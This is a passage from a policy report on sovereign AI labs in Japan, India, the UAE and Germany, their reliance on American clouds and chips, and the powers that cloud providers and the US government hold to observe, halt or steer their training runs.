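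The ministry has since subsidized machines as well as time on them. Data Center Dynamics reported a plan to give five Japanese companies 72.5 billion yen, more than eight times the 2024 sum, to build AI computing in Japan and reduce reliance on American clouds. Sakura Internet, a cloud company, was to get 50.1 billion yen and the telecoms company KDDI 10.2 billion. The state would cover at most half of each investment. These machines stay in Japan under Japanese operators when the subsidy ends, whereas the access to Google's cloud lasted six months. Akimoto's reasons for the policy include data security and Japan's digital trade deficit, which was 6.7 trillion yen in 2024. By March 2025 the supported companies had installed about 9.8 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second), and the ministry expected 60 by March 2028.

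After the first round, METI also let developers spend their GENIAC subsidy with any provider. Many still chose an American one. Watanabe writes that AWS served 12 organisations in the second round. They used 127 servers with H100 chips and 24 with Amazon's own Trainium chips, according to HKU SPACE's *Beyond accelerators*, another copy of an AWS article. At eight per server, that is 1,016 H100s, or about 85 per organisation. Domestic operators were eligible for the same money, but they also needed software that the labs were willing to use and enough chips.

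### Sakana AI: a Japanese operator and an American sales partner

Sakana used the subsidised American clouds in 2024 and has since moved its subsidised work to a Japanese cloud. In June 2026 METI chose Sakana's project as one of 16 for GENIAC's fourth round (*Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models*, 2026). The project runs on Sakura Internet's machines, according to Telecompaper's *Sakura Internet GPU cloud selected for Sakana AI's Geniac AI model project*. For this project, the lab, the cloud operator and the main public funder are all Japanese.

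Sakana's sales are more closely tied to an American company. Google bought a stake of undisclosed size in January 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Google Invests in Sakana AI to Boost Gemini’s Presence in Japan* (2026), Sakana gets to use Google's models and in return helps Google sell Gemini to Japanese companies. Sakana also plans to use Google's platform to serve banks and government agencies, which usually care most about who runs their systems.

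Google is one of many foreign shareholders in Sakana AI. The lab also lists as investors the American investment firms Khosla Ventures, Lux Capital and New Enterprise Associates, the bank Citi, and In-Q-Tel, which it describes as a strategic investment body of the US government. None of these stakes is known to carry a right to choose Sakana's research. But In-Q-Tel's stake gives an organisation linked to the US government a financial interest in the lab, and no such interest has been reported in Mistral.

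Sakana depends most on other developers' models. Its product Fugu combines large language models from several other labs, and Namazu is a Japanese adaptation of open models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model* (Faisal, 2026). Even its current GENIAC project starts from an open model, according to a list from Japan's agriculture ministry, MAFF. If an American lab refused to serve Sakana, Fugu would immediately lose that lab's models, whoever ran Sakana's own machines. Namazu would keep working because Sakana already has the weights.

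Sakana intends to reduce this dependence. In October 2026 it announced Sawara, the first language models it will train from scratch, and it hopes to release a small version in spring 2027 (Sakana AI, 2026). Training them will take far more computing power than its earlier adaptations did, and Sakana has not disclosed who will supply it.

### Sarvam and Noetra: domestic except for the chips

The Indian government wanted Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company, to train its models in India. It gave Sarvam access to 4,096 H100 chips for six months from Indian operators it had approved, such as Jio, Tata Communications and Yotta, Indian Startup News reported. Nvidia names Yotta as Sarvam's partner. Sarvam's investors include the venture capital firms Peak XV and Lightspeed, which is American, according to Entrepreneur India's *Sarvam AI to Build India’s First Homegrown GenAI Platform in Six Months* (2025).

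Published figures for the subsidy differ. Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs* gives 98.68 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), while the government's Press Information Bureau gives 246.72 crore, about $29 million. TICE News' *IndiaAI Mission Powers Sarvam’s Open Source Leap in AI* puts the full cost of the computing at 246.71 crore, which almost exactly matches the second figure; the first is 40 percent of that cost. The difference probably arises because the government normally pays 40 percent of computing costs but decided to pay all of them for companies building foundation models, the large general models on which others are based, as Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* reports.

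If every chip ran for the full six months, Sarvam received about 18 million chip-hours at roughly 138 rupees ($1.60) each. The usual price abroad is $2.30 to $3, according to Inc42. On these figures, India appears to have paid no premium for using domestic operators. Unlike Japan in 2024, it spent the money with companies under its own authority.

In March 2026 Sarvam released a model with 105 billion parameters, about 10.3 billion of them active at a time, under a licence that lets anyone use it. Vultr, an American cloud company, explains in *Sarvam 105b* how to run the model on its machines. So Vultr also serves the model, but Sarvam doesn't depend on it for training.

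Besides chips, Sarvam uses Nvidia's networking equipment, training software, model-serving software and some of its datasets, according to an Nvidia customer story. Most of this would keep working if Nvidia stopped supplying Sarvam, though any part that Nvidia hosts itself would not. Sarvam would find it harder to replace chips or expand. Stanford HAI found that American export controls had considerably delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, which also needed Nvidia chips.

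Japan plans a much larger project at home. The ministry will give 387.3 billion yen to Noetra, a company founded by SoftBank and other Japanese firms, to develop a model that can control robots, according to *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*. That is 46 times what Japan set aside for time on American machines in 2024. Engineers from SoftBank and Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, will work on the model. *Japan steps up sovereign AI ambitions as Noetra launches multimodal AI project* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Noetra plans to use 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which are two generations newer than Sarvam's H100s and which Nvidia still has to deliver.

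### G42: American companies inside a state-backed project

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi with close ties to the government, has given American companies a much larger role. In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, which agreed to run its AI services on Azure. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The seat lets Microsoft learn about G42's plans and vote on some of them, which it could not do by only renting computers to G42.

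G42 developed the first of its Jais Arabic language models with a university in Abu Dhabi and Cerebras, an American chip company. G42 trained the model in California on a supercomputer that Cerebras operated. The United States was therefore the host state, the provider's state and the chip designer's state, although much of the money was Emirati.

American companies could still operate the machines if the computing moved to Abu Dhabi. Under a plan announced in May 2025, G42 would build a 1-gigawatt data centre there, called Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The Emirates, as the host state, could cut the power. G42's own researchers might get to use only part of the computing.

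### Aleph Alpha: a lab that stopped

People once saw Aleph Alpha as Germany's answer to OpenAI. It has since given up developing large language models and now sells specialised AI applications to companies, according to a news report reposted by Infinity Compliance. In April 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere agreed to buy it. Cohere's shareholders would own about 90 percent of the combined company, which would have headquarters in Canada and Germany. The Decoder reported that the Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chain Lidl and already a large Aleph Alpha shareholder, would lead a $600 million investment.

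The deal gives Germany more control over serving models but less over developing them. Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* announced that the combined company would offer its "sovereign" service on STACKIT, Schwarz's own cloud, so a German operator would run the models for German ministries and banks. But Cohere develops the large models, and it has had a compute partnership with a hyperscaler. Germany could stop STACKIT from serving a model, but a company under Canadian authority would mainly decide how to train the next one.

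Fortune (2026) presented the deal as an attempt by middle powers to pool their resources. It cited Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who argues that these countries' share in the benefits of AI depends on computing that comes largely through supply chains that the US or China controls. A merger gives Cohere more customers and more money to spend on computing, but it adds no chips from outside those supply chains.

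### Where each lab stands

| Lab | Largest recent model | Training machines | Operator | Foreign investors or partners | Main serving channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TII, Abu Dhabi | Falcon-180B (2023); up to 34 billion parameters in 2024–2025 | About 4,096 A100s for 73 days (Falcon-180B) | AWS | State institute | Open weights; AWS |
| AI Singapore | SEA-LION; recent versions adapt Google and Alibaba models | Number undisclosed | AWS for the early models | State programme | Open weights |
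| Sakana AI, Tokyo | Adaptations of open models; first model of its own due in 2027 | Number undisclosed | Sakura Internet for its GENIAC project | Google, In-Q-Tel, Khosla and others | Its own service; Google's platform |
| Sarvam, Bengaluru | 105 billion parameters, 10.3 billion at a time | 4,096 H100s for six months | Yotta | Lightspeed and others | Its own service; open weights |
| Noetra, Japan | None yet | 27,500 Rubin chips planned | Undisclosed | Japanese founders | Japanese companies (planned) |
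| G42, Abu Dhabi | Jais, up to 70 billion parameters | Cerebras systems | Cerebras for the first model | Microsoft | Azure; open weights |
| Aleph Alpha, Germany | Has stopped developing large language models | – | – | Cohere (buyer) | STACKIT (planned) |

### Which of them a hyperscaler controls

Amazon had a veto over Falcon-180B and the early SEA-LION models while they were training on its cloud, and Google and Microsoft had one over the first GENIAC projects. No evidence shows that any of these companies chose what the labs trained. Each veto ended when the lab had a finished copy of the weights, though a lab that returned to the same cloud for its next model would face it again.

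The claim that hyperscalers control what a lab develops does not fit Sarvam, which trained on Indian machines, and it won't fit Noetra if a Japanese company operates the planned chips. Google has more power over Sakana's sales than over its development, since it could disrupt the lab's business with banks and ministries without stopping its work at Sakura Internet. G42 comes closest to the stronger claim that an American company helps decide what a lab develops, because Microsoft has a seat on its board, though one seat is far short of a majority.

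### How far they are from the frontier

A restraint agreement would affect only labs that could otherwise pass its limit. A common estimate of the computing used to train a model multiplies the number of parameters it uses at a time by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in its training, and then by six. Falcon-180B trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. For Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model, even training on 40 trillion tokens, a very large amount, would give only 2.5 × 10²⁴. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, more than a hundred times as much as either.

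The gap in chips is just as wide. AWS wrote that its cluster for the American lab Anthropic had nearly 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in October 2025. Sarvam's 4,096 H100s are less than 1 percent as many, and an H100 is only somewhat faster than a Trainium2. CSET puts the American share of the world's AI computing at 75 percent and China's at 15 percent, which leaves 10 percent for all other countries.

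A limit near the frontier would therefore bind none of these labs at present, but a lower one might. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. By the estimate above, neither Falcon-180B nor Sarvam's model reached that threshold, but Sarvam was allocated more chips than its model needed. Its 18 million chip-hours are almost three times the 6.4 million that, according to Watanabe, Meta used for Llama 3 70B. At 40 percent of the chips' rated speed, a fairly typical rate for large training runs, those chip-hours could have supplied about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Inspectors who looked only at Sarvam's released models would not see that it already had enough chips to pass such a limit.

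Noetra could train a much larger model. Even if a Rubin chip were no faster than an H100, running all 27,500 for three months would supply about 8 × 10²⁵ operations at the same 40 percent utilization, and Rubin chips are several times faster. That would bring Noetra within reach of the largest models of 2025, though the frontier will have advanced by the time the chips are running. If Noetra operates them in Japan, Japan would have to sign an agreement for it to bind Noetra, unless the United States used its influence over Nvidia's deliveries before the chips arrived.

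## What a cloud company can see, stop and steer

While TII was training Falcon-180B on Amazon's machines, Amazon could have counted the chips in use and closed TII's account. It is much less certain that Amazon could have learned what TII was teaching the model, or pushed TII to build a different one. A government that acts through a cloud company can use only the powers the company has.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argued that governments should use cloud companies to oversee AI developers, much as they use banks to catch money launderers. They gave providers four roles:

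- securers, who protect models and data from theft;
- record keepers, who store information about who uses how much computing;
- verifiers, who check customers' identities and whether customers are doing what they declared;
- enforcers, who restrict or withdraw access when a customer breaks the rules.

They judged that providers could keep the records and close accounts with existing tools, but that verification was harder and ordinary security would not keep out a determined state-backed hacking group. None of these four roles involves choosing what a customer develops.

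### What the provider can see

Heim and colleagues interviewed cloud companies and read their privacy policies. They found that providers already collect much of the information a regulator would want, because they need it for billing and maintenance.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, address, payment details | Yes | Who is renting |
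| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | The most computing the customer could have used |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | Whether the work resembles training |
| Individual servers | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do | How much computing the customer actually used |
| Content | Code, training data, settings | Not normally | What the model is for |

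Identity checks vary. AWS's main customer agreement, updated in June 2026, requires an email address and a valid means of payment. Sinnet, which runs AWS's Beijing region, can demand a business licence or government-issued identification and suspend customers who don't supply it. A lab that rents thousands of chips will normally have negotiated with the provider's staff, so the provider will usually know the lab's name but may be less sure who ultimately owns it. For the largest customers, Heim and colleagues suggest the checks that banks make on high-risk clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the people behind a company.

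Billing records are the hardest for a customer to falsify, because they come from the provider's own systems. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how a provider could use them, together with allocation logs and usage data, to work out how much computing each customer has had:

Compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds in use

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. The provider would add up all a customer's jobs and check the total against the hours it billed.

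Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 H200 chips, each of which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. In 30 days, that many chips could perform at most 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3.1 × 10²⁴ at 40 percent utilization. The provider could therefore tell from the bill alone that a month's run had stayed below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. For a run longer than about 39 days, it would also need to know the chips' utilization to be sure.

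A provider could also measure a customer's computing use while a training run was under way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a proposal by Egan and Heim that providers track each customer's chip-hours, without looking at its code or data, and issue warnings when the total reaches fixed fractions of a legal limit. But each provider can count only the work on its own machines. Mistral has used several providers, and none of them could have calculated its total computing use without figures from the others.

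The contents of the work are much better protected. AWS promises not to access or use customers' content except to provide its services or to comply with the law or a "binding order of a governmental body". Customers can also encrypt what they store and send. But ordinary chips have to decrypt data before computing on it, so a provider with full control of the machines might still be able to read it then. Confidential computing closes much of this gap with hardware that shields data from the operator during computation.

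Confidential computing hides what is in a model but not how large the job is, because the provider still knows how many chips the customer rented, for how long, and how much power they drew. Heim and colleagues think the same hardware could eventually let a lab prove something about its work, such as what kind of data it used, without showing the provider anything else. The technique needs more development, but it would give regulators information that providers cannot now collect.

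### How well a provider can recognise training

A cloud company cannot tell from the amount of computing alone what a customer did with it. The customer might have used ten thousand chips to train one large model, train many small ones or answer users' questions. Heim and colleagues expected large training runs to stand out because they keep a very large number of chips steadily busy, follow regular patterns of communication and exchange little data with the internet.

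In one study, software trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs at MIT told AI workloads of ten model types apart with 95 percent accuracy. Researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, so accuracy could be lower in a commercial data centre. Even 95 percent might not be enough. Suppose a provider handles 1,000 large jobs in a year, and 20 of them are training runs that customers should have reported. If the software is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of job, it will catch 19 of the 20 but also flag 49 jobs that broke no rule, so the provider would have to investigate 68 jobs to find 19 violations.

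Later work has not found a single measurement that can conclusively identify AI training. Power use alone cannot distinguish it from other heavy computing such as climate simulation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The number format a chip uses is also unreliable evidence, because some labs train in the same low-precision formats that others use to serve models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests watching whether the model's parameters keep changing in memory, as they must during training, and estimates that this method could be ready within three years.

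Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked at the rhythm of power use as well as its level. During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls at the same pace. In simulations, their method recognised at least 96 percent of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, and it gave false alarms 1 percent of the time when the site was serving models instead. They have not yet tested it on a real data centre, where other machinery with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms. The method is also less reliable when the operator tries to hide the training.

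The method uses a meter outside the operator's control, so it could work where there is no cloud company to ask. For example, Mistral will run its own computing at Borlänge, where Sweden could in principle have a meter installed on the power supply.

A provider hardly needs such methods for a lab like Mistral, though. CoreWeave's staff helped Mistral set up its cluster, and CoreWeave advertised the training. Automatic recognition matters more when the provider doesn't know the customer well, or when a government wants to check what the provider reports.

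### How a provider can stop a lab

A provider can stop a customer's work by revoking the credentials that let the customer's staff and software use the machines. Heim and colleagues rate this as highly feasible and note that it is already common among providers. A provider can also halt a single job or reduce the number of chips available to the customer. It usually cannot block one model without disrupting the customer's other work, because it would have to look at the code or data to identify the model.

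AWS's standard agreement lets it suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk, might expose AWS to liability or seriously breaches the agreement. AWS can end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, or at once "in order to comply with the law or requests of governmental entities".

AWS promises not to disclose a customer's content to a government unless the law or a binding order requires it, but it reserves the right to close the customer's account on a government's request alone. A government might therefore find it easier to have a training run stopped than to find out what was in it.

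Microsoft is more restrained in *For Online Services*, the terms it had published by early 2025. If a customer breaches its acceptable use policy, Microsoft promises to suspend service "only to the extent reasonably necessary" and to give reasonable notice unless it believes it must act immediately. Google Cloud warns that a breach of its own policy "may result in suspension or termination, or both". Google (2026) normally gives customers 30 days before a material change to its cloud terms applies, but changes needed to comply with the law are "effective immediately".

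Labs save copies of a model at intervals during training, so a lab that is cut off can resume on other machines if it has kept a copy elsewhere. After an ordinary termination, AWS gives customers who have paid their bills 30 days to retrieve their files. It does not promise this when it ends the agreement for cause or at a government's request. A lab with its only copy on AWS could then lose the model as well as the machines. Under the agreement, customers are responsible for their own backups, and AWS owes no compensation when the service is unavailable and caps most other claims at the previous 12 months' fees.

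These are standard terms, and a lab that reserves thousands of chips can usually negotiate better ones. Mistral's contracts with CoreWeave and Microsoft are not public, but they may include longer notice periods or a right to compensation. Such clauses would protect Mistral in a commercial dispute, but they are unlikely to help much if the law requires the provider to stop serving it.

The provider can also decline to renew the lab's contract. It doesn't have to accuse the lab of anything, and the lab may not learn whether the reason was commercial or political. A lab that knows its contract ends in six months can finish a training run and look for another supplier, so non-renewal is a much weaker way to stop the current model than closing the account. It can still prevent the lab's next model if no other provider has enough free chips.

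### How a provider can steer a lab

To steer a lab's work, a provider needs more than the ability to switch machines on and off. The best public evidence on how providers might do it is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission. Staff used the agency's power to demand company documents to study three American partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic and Google with Anthropic. These involve far more money than any national lab has received from a hyperscaler, so they are a guide to what providers can obtain, not to what Mistral or Sakana has agreed to.

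When chips are scarce, the provider decides which customers wait. A lab that gets half the chips it asked for must train for roughly twice as long or settle for a smaller model. The staff thought a partnership might make a provider more likely to limit computing for its partner's rivals. National labs could plausibly worry about the same thing, since Microsoft, Google and Amazon all sell their own AI models or those of partners in which they have invested billions.

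Prices and credits affect where a lab trains more than what it trains. AWS can raise its standard prices with 30 days' notice. The partnerships gave the AI developers discounted computing but required them to spend a large part of the provider's investment on that provider's cloud. A start-up with a similar deal could still choose which model to train.

Proprietary chips give the provider some influence over the design of the model itself. Engineers fit a model's structure and software to the chips they have so that it runs fast, and a design that works well on Amazon's Trainium may need a lot of work before it runs well on Nvidia's chips. The partnerships also included plans to develop the provider's chips around the developer's models, giving developers some influence over the chips. Some developers in the second round of Japan's GENIAC programme used Trainium. Their models could therefore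 suit Amazon's hardware better than other companies' hardware, but this would not determine what the models were for.

A cloud company also decides which models to list in its marketplace and which to recommend to customers. If Azure's customers mostly buy small models for office work, and Microsoft promotes those models, a lab that depends on Azure for its income has a reason to build more of them. The lab can refuse, but it would lose sales. This influence grows with the share of the lab's revenue that comes through one marketplace.

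The staff also found that, in some cases, providers had board seats, rights to be consulted and exclusive or preferential treatment. Providers could receive data on models' performance and developers' finances, and providers and developers might place engineers in one another's offices. Among the national labs, G42 has given Microsoft a board seat.

### Competition law as a test of influence

Competition authorities have had to judge how much influence a cloud company has over a lab, because they can treat a partnership as a merger only if one company has gained enough influence over the other. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) uses three levels, from lowest to highest, according to the law firm Macfarlanes: "material influence", de facto control and legal control.

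In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), the CMA, the UK competition regulator, asked whether Microsoft could materially influence Mistral's commercial policy, including its strategic direction. Such influence comes most obviously from votes and board seats, but it can also come from supply contracts and financial dependence. The CMA accepted that a computing contract alone could be enough if it made the lab so dependent that the provider could influence its policy. It looked for exclusivity and for restrictions on how Mistral could sell its technology.

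It found that Microsoft did not have material influence:

- Microsoft's €15 million would convert into less than 1 percent of Mistral's shares, with no board seat and no special veto.
- Azure accounted for a "relatively modest proportion" of the computing Mistral had under contract.
- Mistral remained free to sell its models elsewhere, and neither the computing contract nor the sales agreement required Microsoft's consent for Mistral's decisions.
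- The possible joint research did not give Microsoft enough influence to change the result.

The CMA formally opened its inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with Mistral AI on 16 May and reached its decision the next day, after about two weeks of public comment (*Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry*, 2024).

The decision also helps show where Mistral trained its models. The CMA, which had access to Mistral's contracts, wrote that Mistral would continue to get most of its computing from another source for nearly all of the Azure deal's term. The published version omits the source's name, but the finding fits the evidence that CoreWeave was Mistral's main supplier. The CMA therefore examined a minor provider. It did not test whether the main supplier, which had more power to stop Mistral's training, had material influence over Mistral.

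MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* suggested that the CMA had already gone too far. It called the grounds for suspicion "threadbare at best" and argued that the test of dependency was vague enough to cover almost any large technology company's investment in an AI developer. But such a broad test makes the result more informative, because Microsoft's position in Mistral still did not meet it.

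The CMA did conclude that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. But in its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), which closed in March 2025, it decided that the partnership did not qualify for investigation. The law requires a company to acquire a level of control that it did not have before, so long-standing influence was not enough. By the time the inquiry closed, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, about 850 times what it had put into Mistral.

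The European Commission applies a stricter test. It can review a deal under its merger rules only if one company gains "decisive influence" over another through shares or contracts, as the competition lawyer Alex Haffner explained in ITPro's *Microsoft’s Mistral AI partnership has EU regulators concerned*. A Commission spokesperson said in 2024 that the Commission had received the Mistral agreement and would analyse it, but no finding against the deal is known to have followed. Fortune (2024) reported that EU regulators saw no need for a formal investigation of Microsoft's much larger partnership with OpenAI, because it fell short of a takeover. If that partnership did not meet the test, the Mistral deal almost certainly didn't either.

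The FTC staff raised concerns that other developers might lose access to computing and engineers, that partners might find it harder to change providers, and that providers might learn secrets useful for their own products. Announcing the report, Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, warned that partnerships could "create lock-in" and "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs". The staff did not apply a legal test of control. They wrote that their report was not a formal legal or economic analysis and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

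The commissioners voted to release the report on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined, agreed with part of the decision and disagreed with part. That August, Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), a law firm's analysis, described the report's significance under President Trump as uncertain. The report is still useful as evidence of what the contracts contained in 2024.

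All three authorities were concerned with competition between companies, so their tests do not cover everything that matters for a restraint agreement. A provider with no influence over a lab's commercial policy could still be able to end the lab's training run immediately. The CMA's finding is therefore good evidence that Microsoft did not direct Mistral in 2024, but not that Mistral's providers could not stop its training.

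### Refusing a run and directing a lab

A provider that refuses a training run removes one of the lab's options, but the lab still chooses among the rest. If CoreWeave had refused to train a model for Mistral, Mistral could have trained a smaller one, gone to another provider or spent the money on something else.

A provider that attaches conditions to its chips can direct a lab that has no other supplier, but only as far as it can check compliance. Suppose CoreWeave told Mistral to train every model with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. CoreWeave could check much of this from its own records, at least for work on its own machines. If it told Mistral to leave chemistry papers out of the training data, it would need access to the data or would have to take Mistral's word.

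Providers can therefore limit a model's size more easily than they can choose its purpose. This gives them only modest power over most commercial questions, since a lab cares at least as much about data, languages and customers as about the number of operations. But a restraint agreement might set its limit as a number of operations. In enforcing that limit, a provider that can refuse a training run can come close to directing the lab, if the lab cannot get enough chips elsewhere.

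There is no documented case of a cloud company using its control of the machines to make Mistral, or any other national lab in the previous section, build a different model. The FTC staff's summary describes rights of consultation and control in the American partnerships, but it does not identify a model that changed because a provider used those rights. The chip co-development plans are the closest example of a provider influencing a model, but they concern how the model runs on the hardware more than what it is for.

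This is only moderate evidence that providers have never done it. The contracts are confidential, and neither a lab nor its provider has much reason to publicise such a demand. A lab may also avoid a project because it expects its provider to object, leaving no demand to record. When the CMA judges whether an investor has material influence over a company, its guidance lets it consider whether the company would be less willing to pursue a strategy because it expected a conflict with the investor. In 2024 the CMA found no sign that Microsoft had this kind of influence over Mistral, but no authority has published a similar examination of Sakana's relationship with Google or G42's with Microsoft.

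## What the cloud company's government can order

A cloud company can refuse a government's request to close a customer's account, but it cannot lawfully refuse an order based on a statute. The American government's power over a foreign lab therefore depends on what its statutes let it order. Officials can demand a customer's data, forbid American companies to deal with a particular customer, and control where advanced chips go and who uses them. But no American export rule now in force limits the size of the model that a French or Japanese lab may train on an American cloud.

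### How an order reaches a data centre abroad

The nationality principle lets the United States make rules for CoreWeave's conduct in Sweden, but not enforce them there. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case in 1927 that a state may not enforce its rules on another state's territory without that state's consent. American officials therefore can't enter the data centre in Falun and switch off CoreWeave's servers without Sweden's consent, though Swedish officials could.

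The American government can stop a customer's run in Sweden while enforcing its rule only inside the United States. It can order CoreWeave, in New Jersey, to revoke the customer's credentials, which the company's staff can do over the network. If CoreWeave disobeys, a court there can fine the company or punish its managers. The government can also give an AI developer a direct order, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026, but it can't enforce one in the same way against a developer whose managers and offices are in Paris.

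Cloud companies often hold their foreign data centres through local subsidiaries. International law generally treats a company as a national of the state under whose law it is incorporated, so a subsidiary incorporated in Sweden is Swedish even if its parent is American. The American government can still command the parent, which chooses the subsidiary's directors and usually controls the software that runs the data centre. A few American rules, including parts of the sanctions on Iran and Cuba, bind the foreign subsidiary itself.

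American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. US officials who want to make CoreWeave do something in Sweden therefore need a statute that covers conduct abroad, even though the company is American.

Export controls apply to the goods themselves, so they depend less on where the goods are or which company runs them. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the "foreign direct product rule" for advanced computing still applies worldwide. Under that rule, the United States claims authority over certain foreign-made goods because they were made with American technology. The Nvidia chips that Mistral operates at Bruyères-le-Châtel are therefore subject to American export rules, even though they are in France and run by a French company. The United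 States could require a licence before Mistral resold the chips or put them to a restricted use. It would struggle to enforce this directly, since neither Mistral nor the chips are in the United States, but it could block the next delivery of chips to Mistral.

### Data, dealings and chips

The CLOUD Act, sanctions and export controls let the US government do quite different things, though people who worry about American clouds often cite them together.

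| Power | What officials can order | Who has to obey | Could it stop Mistral's training on CoreWeave's machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOUD Act | Hand over stored data for an investigation | Providers within American jurisdiction | No |
| Sanctions | Stop dealing with a named person or company | American people and companies, and anyone in the United States | Yes, if the Treasury listed Mistral |
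| Export controls | Get a licence before sending chips or changing their use | Anyone handling the chips, including foreign companies | Not under the present rules |

The CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) requires a provider within American jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever it stores them. Investigators need a legal basis for each demand. For the contents of a customer's files, this is normally a warrant from a judge who has found probable cause of a crime. The act grew out of a dispute with Microsoft, which refused to comply with a 2013 American warrant for a customer's emails stored in Dublin. An appeals court ruled in 2016 that the law of the time did not cover data abroad, and Congress changed the law in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court.

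For a lab, the data could include code, training data and the weights of an unpublished model. If the lab encrypted its files and kept the keys, the provider might be able to hand over only unreadable copies, because the Act does not require providers to be able to decrypt. European law may also forbid the provider to comply. More importantly, the Act gives officials no power to halt a training run, close an account, or monitor all of a provider's customers to see whether any has passed a limit on training. The Act is evidence that the United States might be able to read some of a European lab's files, but not that it can decide what the lab develops.

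Sanctions can stop a lab's work. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can declare an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Treasury can then forbid dealings with the people and companies it lists. The ban binds American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, companies formed under American law, their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. If the Treasury listed Mistral, CoreWeave would have to cut it off, Microsoft would have to stop selling Mistral's models, and Nvidia would have to stop supplying it. Mistral's American shareholders would need permission to sell their shares.

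Such an order would need no new export rule and could take effect at once. But it would go far beyond limiting training, because it would also stop Mistral's ordinary business with Americans. The Treasury could soften it by licensing particular dealings, which might in theory include training runs below a certain size. The United States mostly uses these listings against hostile governments, terrorist groups and people it accuses of serious wrongdoing, so listing a French AI company over the size of its models would be an extraordinary step against an ally.

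The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods need an export licence for which destinations, users and uses. A licence can carry conditions, such as who may use the chips or what the buyer must report, so officials can use it to steer a project as well as stop one. However, for many years the Commerce Department did not count renting out a chip as exporting it.

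### From the 2009 opinion to the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau treated shipping hardware abroad, transferring code, and letting someone abroad download software as exports. A customer who rents a chip through the cloud sends in data and receives only the results, while the chip stays where it is.

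The opinion became much more important after October 2022, when the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. From 17 November 2023, a supplier also needed a licence to send such chips to a company outside China if that company or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that this headquarters test still applied. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore couldn't buy a thousand H100s unless the supplier had a licence, but it could rent them from a nearby data centre.

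The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was much broader. It would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exceptions that varied by country. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a trade law firm's summary, lists an exception for 18 allies and partners and another for small amounts of computing. The 18 included France and Japan but not India, Singapore or the United Arab Emirates. Most countries outside the group would have had a national allocation through 2027 of 790 million TPP (total processing performance, the American rules' measure of a chip's power), equal to about 50,000 H100s. Sarvam and AI Singapore would then have competed for chips with every other buyer in their countries.

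The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also added a control on the unpublished weights of advanced models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 25 times as many as Falcon-180B took. This control is the closest the United States has come to a general system for licensing where advanced models may be sent.

Industry and allied governments objected. Nvidia argued that the rule would weaken American companies and push customers towards foreign suppliers. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 favoured countries, and the European Commission complained that the rule restricted chip sales to the rest, saying the EU was not a security risk. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce them.

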